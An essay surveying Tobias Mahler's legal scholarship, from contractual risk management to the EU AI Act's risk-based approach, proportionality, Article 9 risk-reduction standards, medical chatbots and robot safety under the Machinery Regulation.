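# Tobias Mahler on risk and proportionality in the EU AI Act

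## From legal risk management to AI law

Tobias Mahler is a professor of law at the University of Oslo. Much of his recent work concerns the Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The EU calls the Act's approach "risk-based", and Mahler asks what that means. In *Between risk management and proportionality* (2022), he argued that the risk levels in the European Commission's draft served mainly to keep the law's duties proportionate, and only secondarily to manage risk. In 2025 he argued that the adopted Act contains several approaches to risk that do not fit together.

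Mahler had worked for years on risk management before he turned to the draft AI Act. That field has its own standards and a fairly strict idea of what a risk-based procedure involves. His doctoral thesis, *Legal Risk Management*, which the University of Oslo's law faculty published in 2010, developed and evaluated parts of a method for lawyers to deal with legal problems before they arise. The thesis dealt mainly with contracts.

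### Risk management for lawyers

The thesis was part of the ENFORCE project, which the Research Council of Norway funded from 2005 to 2009. The project brought together lawyers from Mahler's centre in Oslo, the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law, information scientists from the University of Bergen, and the technology institute SINTEF.

In an early article, *Contractual Risk Management in an ICT Context*, Mahler and Jon Bing started from a prediction by Richard Susskind, a writer on the future of the legal profession, that lawyers would move from solving legal problems to preventing them. Mahler and Bing pointed out that law students learn a reactive method, in which a lawyer receives a set of facts, looks for the relevant sources, interprets them, resolves any conflict between the norms and applies the result. This works well once something has gone wrong, but it gives little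 guidance to a lawyer who is drafting a contract and has to work out what might go wrong. Law firms did advertise "legal risk management", but Mahler and Bing found that the phrase rarely referred to any particular method.

So they borrowed one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined risk as the combination of the probability of an event and its consequences. Article 3(2) of the AI Act has nearly the same definition, combining the probability of a harm with its severity. The example on the University of Oslo's page about the thesis is a bridge. An engineer identifies a risk, such as an earthquake bringing the bridge down. The engineer then estimates how likely this is and how bad it would be, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and considers what the possible countermeasures would cost and achieve. The field calls these steps identification, estimation, evaluation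 and treatment.

Unlike an engineer, a lawyer who follows the same steps has to deal with events that happen only because of a legal rule. Mahler and Bing call these normative events, and a fine from the Norwegian data protection authority is one example. Other losses are economic and not prescribed by any norm, such as when a competitor obtains a firm's confidential data and takes part of its market, but a confidentiality clause can make such a loss less likely. Legal risk management therefore covers both risks that are themselves legal and risks that a lawyer can treat by legal means. A contract can also be a source of risk, because a clause may create a new liability or be so unclear that the parties end up in a dispute over it.

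Defining legal risk and reasoning about probability remained difficult. In *Defining Legal Risk*, Mahler (2007) reported that definitions differed widely and that none seemed to be generally accepted, and he proposed his own based on norm theory. Lawyers seldom calculate, and according to an old Latin maxim, judges do not calculate at all. Mahler and Bing were certain that analysing consequences was useful, but they left open how far reasoning about probabilities would help in law.

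### A contract as a worked example

In *A Case Study on Legal Risk Management in ICT Outsourcing*, Mahler (2007) tried the method on a real dispute. The energy supplier Powergen had outsourced customer services to Vertex, but the relationship broke down and ended in litigation. Mahler first performed what the American lawyer Louis Brown called a legal autopsy, a search for the initial mistake that led to the trouble. He then went back to the situation in 2004 and asked whether a risk analysis from Powergen's side could have avoided some of that trouble.

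The autopsy found several weaknesses in the contract. Its service levels did not cover important aspects of Staywarm, a special type of account for elderly and vulnerable customers. They also set no measure of performance for the customer calls and back-office work in India. Powergen had to wait four years before it could terminate for convenience (without having to show a breach).

Mahler then listed the incidents that could have been foreseen and rated the likelihood and consequence of each as low, medium or high. His ratings fit easily into a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other. Each illustrative score below is likelihood times consequence, with low counted as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

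| Likelihood | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Medium | 2: a lawsuit causes extra cost and work | 4: Staywarm debts go unpaid | 6: poor service keeps driving customers away |
| Low | 1 | 2: a lawsuit blocks termination; unauthorised data processing harms Powergen's reputation | 3 |

These scores put the risks in the same order as Mahler's ranking. The next step is to compare them with an acceptance criterion, a rule set in advance for how much risk is tolerable. One of his examples is to treat all major risks and monitor the medium ones. Suppose "major" means a score of 6 or more, "medium" means 3 to 5, and Powergen accepts anything lower.

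The loss of customers scores 6, so under this criterion it needs treatment. Mahler proposed a better exit strategy and a better service-level agreement for the Indian operations. If measurable service levels reduced the likelihood from medium to low, and an earlier way out reduced the consequence from high to medium, the score would fall to 2. Powergen could accept this residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment. The Staywarm debts score 4, so they require only monitoring, but Mahler also suggested clarifying who was responsible for them. He suggested either accepting the risk that a lawsuit would block termination, because it was unlikely, or removing the power to seek interim relief in court.

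One entry on Mahler's list was an opportunity. Unauthorised data processing in India could hurt Powergen's reputation, but it could also give the company a ground for ending a contract it no longer wanted. Whether an event counts as a harm depends on whose interests the analyst is protecting, so Mahler asked for the consequences to be assessed separately for each party. A party that benefits from a risk to the other typically has no interest in managing it.

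The case does not prove much. The ratings take the perspective of 2004, but Mahler presented them in 2007, when the outcome was known, and a missing yardstick is much easier to spot after a court case about it. Mahler himself was cautious about what the case proves. Under the heading "Chain of causality?" he listed other factors that can produce a good contract with few incidents, including experience, the quality of the contract model and of the project management, and a market that allows a choice.

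The example is more useful for showing where judgement enters, since the grid does not determine that 6 is too much and 4 is tolerable. Powergen can set that threshold according to its own appetite for risk. A legislature that attaches duties to "high-risk" AI sets a threshold for everybody else, and it is fair to ask whether it did so by estimating likelihoods and consequences or in some other way.

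### From domain names to robots

Mahler next worked on the governance of internet domain names. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the private body that coordinates the domain name system, was opening the market for new endings such as .berlin or .music. His earlier method was immediately useful because applicants had to submit a contingency plan. To get the highest score, they had to show that they had identified their key risks, including legal ones, as Mahler explained in a 2011 paper listed by the University of Oslo. In *Assessing legal risks of closed generic top-level domains* (2014), he examined applications that had gone badly. Heinz had wanted .ketchup and Amazon .book for internal use only, with no registrations by outsiders. By then the companies had either withdrawn such applications or faced converting them into open domains.

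His book *Generic Top-Level Domains* (2019) treats ICANN's rulebook as transnational private regulation, meaning rules that a private body makes and that operate across borders alongside national and international law. Private bodies also develop most technical standards. Mahler writes in a 2024 author biography that he participates in developing standards for artificial intelligence, but he doesn't name a committee or a standard.

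According to the same biography, Mahler advised the European Commission on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. In *Legal Analysis of the Intermediary Service Providers of Non-hosting Nature*, a study for the Commission dated July 2020, Schwemer, Mahler and Styri (2021) examined companies that help to run the internet without storing their customers' content. In November 2020 slides titled *Reforming the liability of non-hosting intermediaries*, Schwemer, Mahler and Styri (2020) judged that the existing rules on intermediaries, which dated from 2000, had aged well but that things had changed. They expected the Commission's proposal the following month.

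In 2018 Mahler and three co-authors wrote about healthcare robots that depend on cloud services. Their concerns included the division of responsibility when such a robot causes harm and the consent of vulnerable users. From 2019 he spoke regularly about VIROS ("Vulnerability in the Robot Society"), a project led by his Oslo colleague Lee Bygrave. The University of Oxford's profile *Lee Bygrave* describes the project's subject as the legal and ethical implications of AI-empowered robotics. Mahler's work on robots led him to product safety law, the subject of Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, and of a related article on medical chatbots.

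In 2024 Mahler was deputy director of the Oslo centre and on research leave in Lisbon. By 30 September 2025 he was its acting director. He used that title, along with professor, when he signed the University of Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), a response by six legal researchers to the Norwegian government's draft AI law.

### Legal technology and teaching

Mahler's work on technology as a tool for lawyers also began with risk. He and Bing suggested borrowing CORAS, a graphical language for security analysis with notation for assets, threats, risks and treatments, so that lawyers and computer scientists without a shared vocabulary could at least look at the same diagram. He later turned to visualising legal rules, giving a talk in 2012 titled "A Graphical User Interface for Legal Texts?" and contributing a chapter, "Visualisation of legal norms", to a 2014 volume in honour of Bing. A 2016 paper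 with Kevin McGillivray and Samson Esayas applied the idea to contract terms and data protection requirements for users of cloud computing.

Mahler is a co-founder of the Legal Innovation Lab Oslo (LILO), which the Centre for Experiential Legal Learning and the law faculty set up in spring 2021. According to the University of Oslo's announcement, the lab helps students with their own legal technology projects and requires no programming skills. It has also invited founders to talk about their companies. The university announced that the first would be Mia Westby of Lawyered, a platform with simple contract templates for everyday agreements.

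Mahler's output on AI in legal practice is modest. The main item is a 50-page report he co-authored, *Mapping legal tech in Norway* (Aabakken, Eguia and colleagues, 2023). The two first-listed authors, both students, did most of the data collection and drafting between May and November 2022, so most of the work predates ChatGPT. Mahler discussed ChatGPT in a 2023 episode of the Norwegian law podcast Juspodden, whose title is a question about whether robot lawyers are next. The faculty has a course called "Legal Technology: Artificial Intelligence and Law", and the University of Oslo says that a member of LILO's steering group lectures on it. Mahler has also taught engineers. In 2021 he and three colleagues gave a tutorial on the ethical, legal and technical sides of home and healthcare robots at an international robotics conference.

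### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act imposes four main sets of rules. It prohibits some practices, including certain ways of predicting whether a person will commit a crime and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It sets heavy duties for high-risk AI systems, whose providers must, among other things, run a risk management system and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets EU requirements before it goes on sale. It requires transparency in certain situations, so that people know, for example, when they are dealing with a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and form part of many systems. Most other AI systems face few or no duties under the Act.

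A system can be high-risk under Article 6 because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment and education. The University of Oslo researchers pointed out in their consultation response that the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers only systems in Annex III, and not all of those. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI medical device outside that list has no such right under the Act, although the device is high-risk.

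The AI Act's timetable changed in 2026 with an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's German text of the amendment, *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and also amends the EU's regulations on machinery and civil aviation. The National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties and banned "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm BAHR.

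| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on nudification apps | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Norway is outside the EU and has to adopt the Act through the European Economic Area. Its draft law went out for consultation on 30 June 2025 and drew nearly 150 responses. BAHR says the process is behind schedule. Norwegian firms whose AI systems produce output for use in the EU already have to comply with the Act's transparency duties.

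## 2021–2022: risk levels as a way to keep the law proportionate

Mahler first analysed the AI Act's approach to risk when the Act was still a draft (the Proposal), which the European Commission had published in April 2021. He finished his paper that September, and the *Nordic Yearbook of Law and Informatics* published it in March 2022. He wanted to know whether the Commission had applied the concept of risk coherently.

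Mahler counted 344 uses of the word "risk" in the Proposal, and the documents published with it contain many more, so many parts of the Proposal were "risk-based" in some sense. Article 9, for example, required the provider of a high-risk AI system to run its own risk management system. But the Commission used the phrase "clearly defined risk-based approach" only for the use of risk levels as thresholds for legal duties. As in the adopted Act, the consequences of these levels ranged from a ban to no specific duties.

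Mahler asked what problem, if any, this approach solved.

### A lawmaker doing risk management?

Mahler accepted that "at some level" the EU was managing the risks of AI. It had identified them as a concern, sorted them by level and proposed law to treat them, which looks a lot like the risk management procedure he had earlier recommended to lawyers. But he saw indications that the approach was less rigorous than it first appeared.

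Later work by other scholars supports him on this. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the Commission had admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations that used closed questions and pre-suggested answers. The Act contains criteria for changing Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, but Ebers found no EU document explaining how the Commission had applied them when it drew up the list. The Council and the European Parliament then proposed further entries with little or no justification. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, also criticised the role of empirical knowledge in the Proposal, and Ebers quotes their conclusion that regulators were "generally disinterested in statistical evidence".

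A reader who disagreed with Mahler's ratings in the Powergen study could say which one was wrong. Recruitment may belong in Annex III, but readers cannot check that decision in the same way because the EU did not show the reasoning behind it.

### The breadth of the definition

Mahler's own explanation starts from the definition of AI. The Proposal covered software that used any technique listed in its Annex I and generated outputs for objectives set by people. The list included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches and, as quoted in the *Introduction to the De lege Yearbook 2021*, "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) that even software using a basic linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) would qualify, and asked what software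 is not ultimately based on logic or knowledge.

A law with such a broad scope can't sensibly impose the same heavy duties on everything it covers. Mahler thought a blanket regulation of all AI might have put excessive obligations on producers and users, and held back socially useful and profitable technology. It could also have conflicted with Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which says that the content and form of EU action must not exceed what is necessary to achieve the Treaties' objectives. A protocol to the Treaties adds that lawmakers must minimise burdens on businesses and citizens and keep them commensurate with the aim. Mahler calls this principle legislative proportionality.

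A spam filter and a tool that screens CVs both sort incoming texts, and both can easily meet the Proposal's definition of AI. If the EU had passed a blanket law that extended the Proposal's high-risk duties to every AI system, the two providers would have had to do roughly the following.

| Duty | CV-screening tool | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for possible harms, such as rejecting qualified women more often, and reduce them | Look for possible harms, such as hiding a letter from a hospital, and reduce them |
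| Data governance | Examine past hiring decisions for bias | Examine the sample of messages for bias |
| Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Build in automatic logs |
| Human oversight | Let a recruiter overrule a rejection | Let a person overrule the filter |
| Conformity assessment | Complete it before sale | Complete it before sale |

Under the Proposal, the duties for the CV tool stay the same, because recruitment is in Annex III. The spam filter's provider no longer has those duties, but may follow a voluntary code of conduct.

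This comparison shows why Mahler called the result paradoxical. The risk levels do not make the CV tool any safer than a blanket law would. They only free the spam filter's provider from having to manage the filter's risks. Mahler concluded that the approach served primarily to keep the law proportionate, even though its name suggests that it manages risk.

### Does one purpose exclude the other?

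The argument depends on what one compares the Proposal with. Without any AI law, the provider of the CV tool would have had none of the duties in the table, so the Proposal does reduce risk to the extent that those duties work. Mahler did not deny this, and he described risks as the Proposal's main object and justification. His claim is about what the division into risk levels adds.

His explanation works less well for the prohibitions. Under a blanket law with uniform duties, a public authority could have run a social scoring system as long as it met the requirements. The Proposal banned such systems, so here the risk levels led to a stricter rule, which the need to rein in a broad definition can't explain.

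Proportionality also depends on getting the risks roughly right. Sparing the spam filter makes sense only if it is less dangerous than the CV tool. If the Commission put a harmless use in Annex III, its provider carries a needless burden, and if it left out a dangerous one, the people affected lose protection. The lack of rigour that Mahler noticed is therefore a problem for proportionality too, and the two purposes are harder to separate than the word "paradoxically" suggests.

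The EU was open about aiming for proportionality. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission promised to limit the law to the minimum necessary requirements, and Recital 26 of the adopted Act presents the risk-based approach as the way to introduce "a proportionate and effective set of binding rules". Mahler's conclusion will mainly surprise readers who take "risk-based" in its risk-management sense.

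Dunn and De Gregorio, in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by comparing three EU laws or proposals that differ in who assesses the risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that processes personal data assesses the risk and chooses its safeguards. The draft Digital Services Act divided online intermediaries into four categories, but left very large platforms to assess and reduce many of their own risks. Under the AI Act, the legislator and the Commission do most of the assessing, and providers have little discretion. Dunn and De Gregorio nevertheless found the same goal in all three, an "optimal" balance between preventing harm and avoiding over-regulation.

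For Dunn and De Gregorio, a risk-based approach in EU digital law normally means proportionality, so there isn't much of a paradox. They conceded that the AI Act is more rigid than the GDPR, because its fixed list treats every tool in a category as high-risk, whereas a company under the GDPR can adjust its safeguards to its own situation. They still thought that having different rules for different risks was enough to make proportionality the AI Act's central aim.

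Political scientists and sociologists have studied the Commission's economic motives. Paul, in *The Politics of Regulating Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, approached the subject from the perspective of the "competition state", a state that prioritises its economic competitiveness. Krarup and Horst (2023), in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, asked how the EU's market making fits with its ambition to lead on ethical AI. The AI Act's legal basis gives some support to this line of inquiry. The EU has no general power to harmonise national laws on fundamental rights, so it used Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to remove barriers to trade in the internal market.

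A wish to build a market would explain the light treatment of spam filters as well as proportionality does. The two explanations differ for high-risk systems, because proportionality limits regulation, while a Commission that wants buyers to trust European AI may have a reason to regulate some uses strictly. Mahler's explanation is about what the risk levels do within the law, so it can be correct whatever the Commission's economic motives were.

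### Ebers and the missing benefits

Ebers also reads the approach as a way to keep legislation proportionate. But he judges the Act by that standard, and thinks the EU chose the right approach and carried it out badly. One of his main complaints is that the Act weighs harms without properly weighing benefits. People usually take risks to gain something, so a lawmaker deciding whether a risk is acceptable has to ask what society would lose without the AI system.

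Ebers gives an example from medicine. Some neural networks are more accurate than simpler programs, but nobody can fully explain how they reach their results. EU medical device law allows a manufacturer to argue that the benefit to patients outweighs this opacity. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act, which applies to many of the same devices, also allows that argument.

He also thinks the definition of AI in the adopted Act is still too broad and covers almost all software. That is probably an overstatement, since Recital 12 excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people. But his underlying point holds for many systems within the definition, because Annex III sorts systems mainly by use. A predictable CV-screening tool can therefore face the same requirements as one that its own developers do not fully understand.

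Ebers believes the Commission can fix much of this without a new law, by issuing guidelines and amending Annex III. When the Commission adds or modifies a use in the annex, it already has to consider the likely benefits. Ebers wants it to treat benefits as a separate criterion to weigh against the risks, and to base its categories on evidence. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported his paper. Such an association has an obvious interest in having regulators count the benefits of AI, but that interest doesn't make the gap in the Act any smaller.

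### How much risk reduction does Article 9 demand?

The risk levels determine which providers have duties, but a duty can also be disproportionate because it is too demanding. This matters most for Article 9 of the Proposal, which required providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Any residual risk also had to be "acceptable".

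Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, drew partly on Mahler. They noted that he had not directly addressed the provision on reducing risk "as far as possible", and extended his concern about disproportionate burdens to the provider's own risk management. They considered this wording unworkable because it left no room for considering cost and left unclear when a provider could stop reducing risk.

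Their best evidence comes from medical devices. The Proposal's wording closely followed the EU regulation on such devices, which also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. But that regulation defines the phrase as meaning as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio, and the Commission left this definition out of the Proposal. The Commission had also insisted on a strict reading in 2010, when it objected to an international standard that allowed manufacturers to consider costs. A later European version of the standard ruled out economic considerations.

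An industry group for notified bodies (outside organisations that certify products) reported uncertainty about how far risk had to be reduced before a device could go on sale. Some consultants told their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. So companies still thought about money under the strict rule, but they had a reason to hide it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that an open test of reasonableness would be more proportionate and more trustworthy. They called for detailed guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected, so that companies would not apply the test alone.

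Another standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", lies between a strict reading and a simple comparison of costs and benefits. It requires a provider to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The difference is easiest to see with invented figures for the CV tool.

| Possible measure | Cost | Value of harm avoided | Cost-benefit test | As low as reasonably practicable | As far as possible |
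|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biased examples from the training data | €20,000 | €100,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| Add a second model that flags doubtful rejections | €60,000 | €40,000 | Not required | Probably required | Required |
| Collect new data and rebuild the tool | €500,000 | €10,000 | Not required | Not required | Required |

The adopted Article 9 is milder than the Proposal in some respects. Besides known risks, providers have to identify only "reasonably foreseeable" ones, and Article 9(3) covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", rather than "as far as possible", and the residual risk must still be acceptable. The Parliament had proposed an explicit test of reasonableness for this step, but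 the final text omits it.

Göhsl (2025) examined these duties from the perspective of law and economics in *Risk Management under the AI Act*, a talk that preceded a full article. In the article, Göhsl argues that a provider should take a further measure only while its additional cost is lower than its additional benefit, as in the economic analysis of negligence. On this view, anything stricter wastes resources and conflicts with the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation. Göhsl then has the provider weigh the residual risk against the system's usefulness. A medical device could therefore keep a somewhat higher risk than AI in a recreational boat, although both can be high-risk under the Act.

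The wording supports this reading less than Göhsl suggests. A measure can be technically feasible but ruinously expensive, as the last row of the table illustrates. Göhsl replies that the new phrase merely emphasises safety by design, but it appears where the provision used to say "as far as possible", so it is natural to read it as the replacement. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* takes a middle course, reading Article 9 as requiring risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. This standard fits a law that gives weight to both protection and innovation, although the Act does not use that wording either.

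All these tests are difficult to apply when the harm has no price. The €40,000 in the table rests on an unstated judgement about how much it is worth to spare applicants from discrimination. Göhsl acknowledges the problem and cites Mahler's 2022 paper, which says that providers often lack the data to quantify risks in their context. The proposed solution is to quantify what one can, describe the rest in words, and document the reasons for each trade-off. That makes the decision easier to examine, but somebody still has to decide how much discrimination risk is acceptable, and Göhsl would leave this to the provider's management.

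Göhsl also worries that courts will judge providers too harshly once something has gone wrong, because people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. Company law addresses a similar problem with the business judgment rule. When a business decision fails, the court asks whether the managers acted in good faith and on adequate information, and does not judge them by the outcome. Göhsl would apply the same logic to Article 9, but concedes that the rule was made for decisions about the company itself. The comparison is weakest on this point, because shareholders choose to invest in a company and share in its profits, while a job applicant usually has no say in whether an employer uses a screening tool.

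## 2023–2024: robots and medical chatbots under product safety law

Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. Whether AI in a product is high-risk depends largely on other EU laws, and Mahler's next two articles are about the consequences. One is about a medical chatbot whose provider may avoid the high-risk duties, and the other about robots whose manufacturers may have to meet similar duties under two laws.

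### How product law makes AI high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a conformity assessment by an outside organisation, normally a notified body. If the manufacturer may do the whole assessment itself, the system is not high-risk under Article 6(1), although Annex III may still cover it.

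The Medical Device Regulation, for example, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from least to most risky. All must meet the same general safety and performance requirements, so the class mainly determines who checks them. Manufacturers can assess most class I devices themselves, while a notified body takes part in assessing the rest.

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, the line between class I and class IIa now also determines whether the provider has any of the Act's high-risk duties. If a dangerous AI device is wrongly placed in class I, patients lose the protection of both the outside check and the duties on data, logs and human oversight.

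In *Doctor Chatbot*, Hauglid and Mahler (2023) still thought it reasonable to build on existing product law. Authorities and companies already know how to check medical devices under that law, and the Commission wanted to add rules only for risks specific to AI. But this approach works only if the existing device classes account for those risks.

### A chatbot in the lowest class

Mahler and Mathias Hauglid, then a doctoral researcher at UiT the Arctic University of Norway, compared the Medical Device Regulation with the Proposal. They expected the Proposal to classify most medical AI with significant safety risks as high-risk, and looked for exceptions.

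Hauglid and Mahler's main example is a chatbot that provides therapy for conditions such as depression. Such a chatbot is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to treat an illness, but providers often say that their product is only for information or wellness, which can keep it outside the Medical Device Regulation. ChatGPT has a general purpose, so it is not a medical device. Hauglid and Mahler assumed that the manufacturer openly offers the chatbot as treatment, and then looked for a rule that would put it in a higher risk class than class I.

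Rule 11 covers software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions and software that monitors physiological processes. Both normally belong in class IIa or higher, while other software stays in class I. The rule reflects an assumption that software on its own is dangerous mainly because it may give somebody wrong information. Hauglid and Mahler concluded that Rule 11 does not cover a therapy chatbot, because it treats the patient without a clinician in between.

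Rule 22 seems a closer fit, since it puts in class III therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the patient's treatment. A chatbot that judges a patient's mood and adapts the conversation seems to have such a function. But the rule covers only devices that support, modify, replace or restore "biological functions or structures", and Hauglid and Mahler did not think that talking therapy fits those words.

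The official guidance did not settle which class the chatbot belonged in. In 2019 the Medical Device Coordination Group, an EU expert body, listed software that adapts depression treatment to its own diagnostic feedback as an example of a class III device under Rule 22. In its 2021 guidance, the group left out this example and mentioned devices such as defibrillators and automated insulin delivery systems. Hauglid and Mahler followed the wording of the rule and put the chatbot in class I.

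Their reading is plausible, but both steps are debatable. The words they quote from Rule 11 do not require a human to make the therapeutic decision, so the chatbot's own assessment of the patient might count as information used for such a decision. A psychiatrist may also not accept that relieving depression leaves biological functions untouched. These doubts don't help patients much, though, because the manufacturer makes the initial choice of class. Depending on the reading, the same chatbot belongs in either the lowest class or the highest, and if the manufacturer chooses class I, no notified body will review that choice before the chatbot goes on sale.

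Chatbots could cause serious harm. Hauglid and Mahler cite research suggesting that they may fail to notice that a patient is suicidal, and that users can become dependent on them. A chatbot can also be unpredictable while sounding convincing. The Commission had named unpredictability and partial autonomy among its reasons for regulating AI, so the Proposal would have missed a system with the features that worried its drafters.

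### The tool that writes the patient's record

The second example is an AI system that listens to a consultation and enters the information in the patient's health record. A mistake is a familiar medical risk, because another doctor may later rely on the record. It is hard to say whether the tool is a medical device. If it is, Rule 11 puts it above class I and it becomes high-risk.

In *SNITEM*, the EU's Court of Justice indicated that software is not a medical device if it only stores, archives, compresses or searches data without modifying or interpreting them. A tool that drafts a summary and a clinical assessment clearly does more. A tool that only transcribes speech is harder to classify, although Hauglid and Mahler thought that even a little interpretation would probably make it a medical device.

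The table sets out their results under Article 6(1).

| System | Medical device? | Class | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot offered as treatment for depression | Yes | I, on their reading | No |
| Similar chatbot offered for wellness | Probably not | None | No |
| Tool that transcribes a consultation | Uncertain | IIa or higher if it is a device | Only if it is a device |
| Tool that drafts summaries and assessments | Probably | IIa or higher | Probably |

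The amount of output software generates is a poor guide to its danger. A transcription tool's error in dropping "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" can matter more than a clumsy summary. The legal test also gives providers a reason to play down what their tools do, as Hauglid and Mahler pointed out.

They discussed several remedies. Other scholars had suggested adding all medical or health-related AI to Annex III, but Hauglid and Mahler thought this would burden many low-risk applications. They preferred one of two narrower changes:

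- Annex III could cover AI systems that meet the definition of a medical device, whatever their class.
- The Medical Device Regulation could get a new classification rule for generative AI that provides treatment responses autonomously.

The new rule is the better answer to the chatbot problem because it targets what makes the chatbot risky. The change to Annex III would also cover simple class I devices that use AI, which is hard to reconcile with Mahler's earlier argument that the risk levels should keep duties proportionate. Neither change would cover a tool that is not a medical device. For such tools, Hauglid and Mahler suggested interpreting the definition of a device in light of the regulation's purpose, so that a transcription tool could count as a device because its errors are typical medical risks. That would protect patients, but a company would have to assess how risky its tool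 is before it knew which law applied.

### A robot law without the word "robot"

Mahler's October 2024 article on robotics discusses the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies in full from 2027. Its requirements do not use the words "robot" or "artificial intelligence", but its definition of machinery covers linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part. Most physical robots meet this definition, though the regulation excludes some products, such as certain vehicles and household appliances.

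The regulation deals with AI through two properties, autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour". Mahler thought engineers would find these terms more concrete than the AI Act's definition of AI.

Manufacturers of autonomous mobile machinery must provide a supervisory function that lets a person stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe state. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also either stay within a set zone or be able to detect obstacles. In Mahler's hospital example, a transport robot could stay in the pharmacy and laboratory wings, where trained staff work, while a robot in the public corridors would have to detect patients and visitors.

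Self-evolving behaviour is a problem because a robot may learn to do something that nobody considered in the original risk assessment. The manufacturer must therefore keep the robot within a defined "task and movement space". Mahler noted that this will be difficult because the user often decides what a robot does and where, and a software update or a new arm can change both. He expected technical standards to work out the details.

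The older approach to machine safety was to keep people away from dangerous machines, but the new Machinery Regulation also covers machines that share a space with people. These machines must respond to people appropriately and tell their operators what they are going to do and why. Manufacturers must consider psychological stress as well as physical injury. In the article, Mahler mentions that a robot's height might intimidate patients or children. He is more careful in a shorter version, *Navigating the Machinery Regulation*, where he says it is unclear whether the duty extends beyond the operator to such third parties.

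Much of this is what regulation scholars call meta-regulation. The law requires manufacturers to assess and control their own risks, and leaves most of the technical solutions to them and to standards bodies. It also leaves a large gap after the sale. A robot must allow for supervision, but the Machinery Regulation does not specify when a hospital must provide a supervisor.

### The emergency stop

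A hospital robot might have an emergency stop that uses machine learning to recognise danger. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The stop device therefore meets both conditions in Article 6(1) of the AI Act and is a high-risk AI system. Its classification is less clear if the manufacturer trains the device once and then freezes it, because its behaviour arguably no longer evolves.

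The robot's other software does not become high-risk just because it runs on the same machine. A program for migration control may be high-risk under Annex III, and the AI Act prohibits some uses of emotion recognition at work, but these rules apply whether the software runs on a robot or a laptop.

Machinery law treats machine learning in a safety function as a reason for an outside check, whereas the medical device rules were mostly written to address wrong information and effects on the body. Article 6(1) therefore covers the stop device but not the chatbot, which is a good argument for the new rule Hauglid and Mahler propose for medical device law.

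When Mahler wrote, the manufacturer of the stop device had overlapping duties under the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Both laws required a design that allows a person to oversee the system and intervene. Both also required records, but the Machinery Regulation required data on safety-related decisions to be kept for one year, while the AI Act required event logs to be kept for at least six months.

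Mahler expected the different periods to cause practical difficulties. A manufacturer can largely avoid these by keeping everything for a year, since six months is only a minimum. Deciding what to record is harder, because "events" differ from data about decisions. The records may also contain personal data, such as images of patients, which the GDPR lets the manufacturer keep only as long as necessary. The AI Act's retention rule allows for this limit, unlike the Machinery Regulation's.

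### One law for robots?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a proposal on the legal questions that robotics and AI would raise over the following 10 to 15 years. The EU responded with several separate laws. Mahler accepted that robots would need new rules in the medium to long term, but he advised against a single law for now.

His reason was the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until people use it widely, but by then it is hard to control. Mahler concluded that the EU should proceed step by step and first see how the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act work in practice. He also thought that questions about the use of robots often depend too much on the setting to be settled by a general law, and that national or sector-specific rules could fill the gaps.

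Vecellio Segate and Daly had taken the opposite view in 2023, calling for a full EU regulation on smart collaborative robots. Their concern was safety at work, including robots that would themselves enforce safety rules. They also held that the new Machinery Regulation did not deal with smart robotics. Mahler disputed this, and his account of the regulation's rules on autonomy and self-evolving behaviour shows that he was right on that point.

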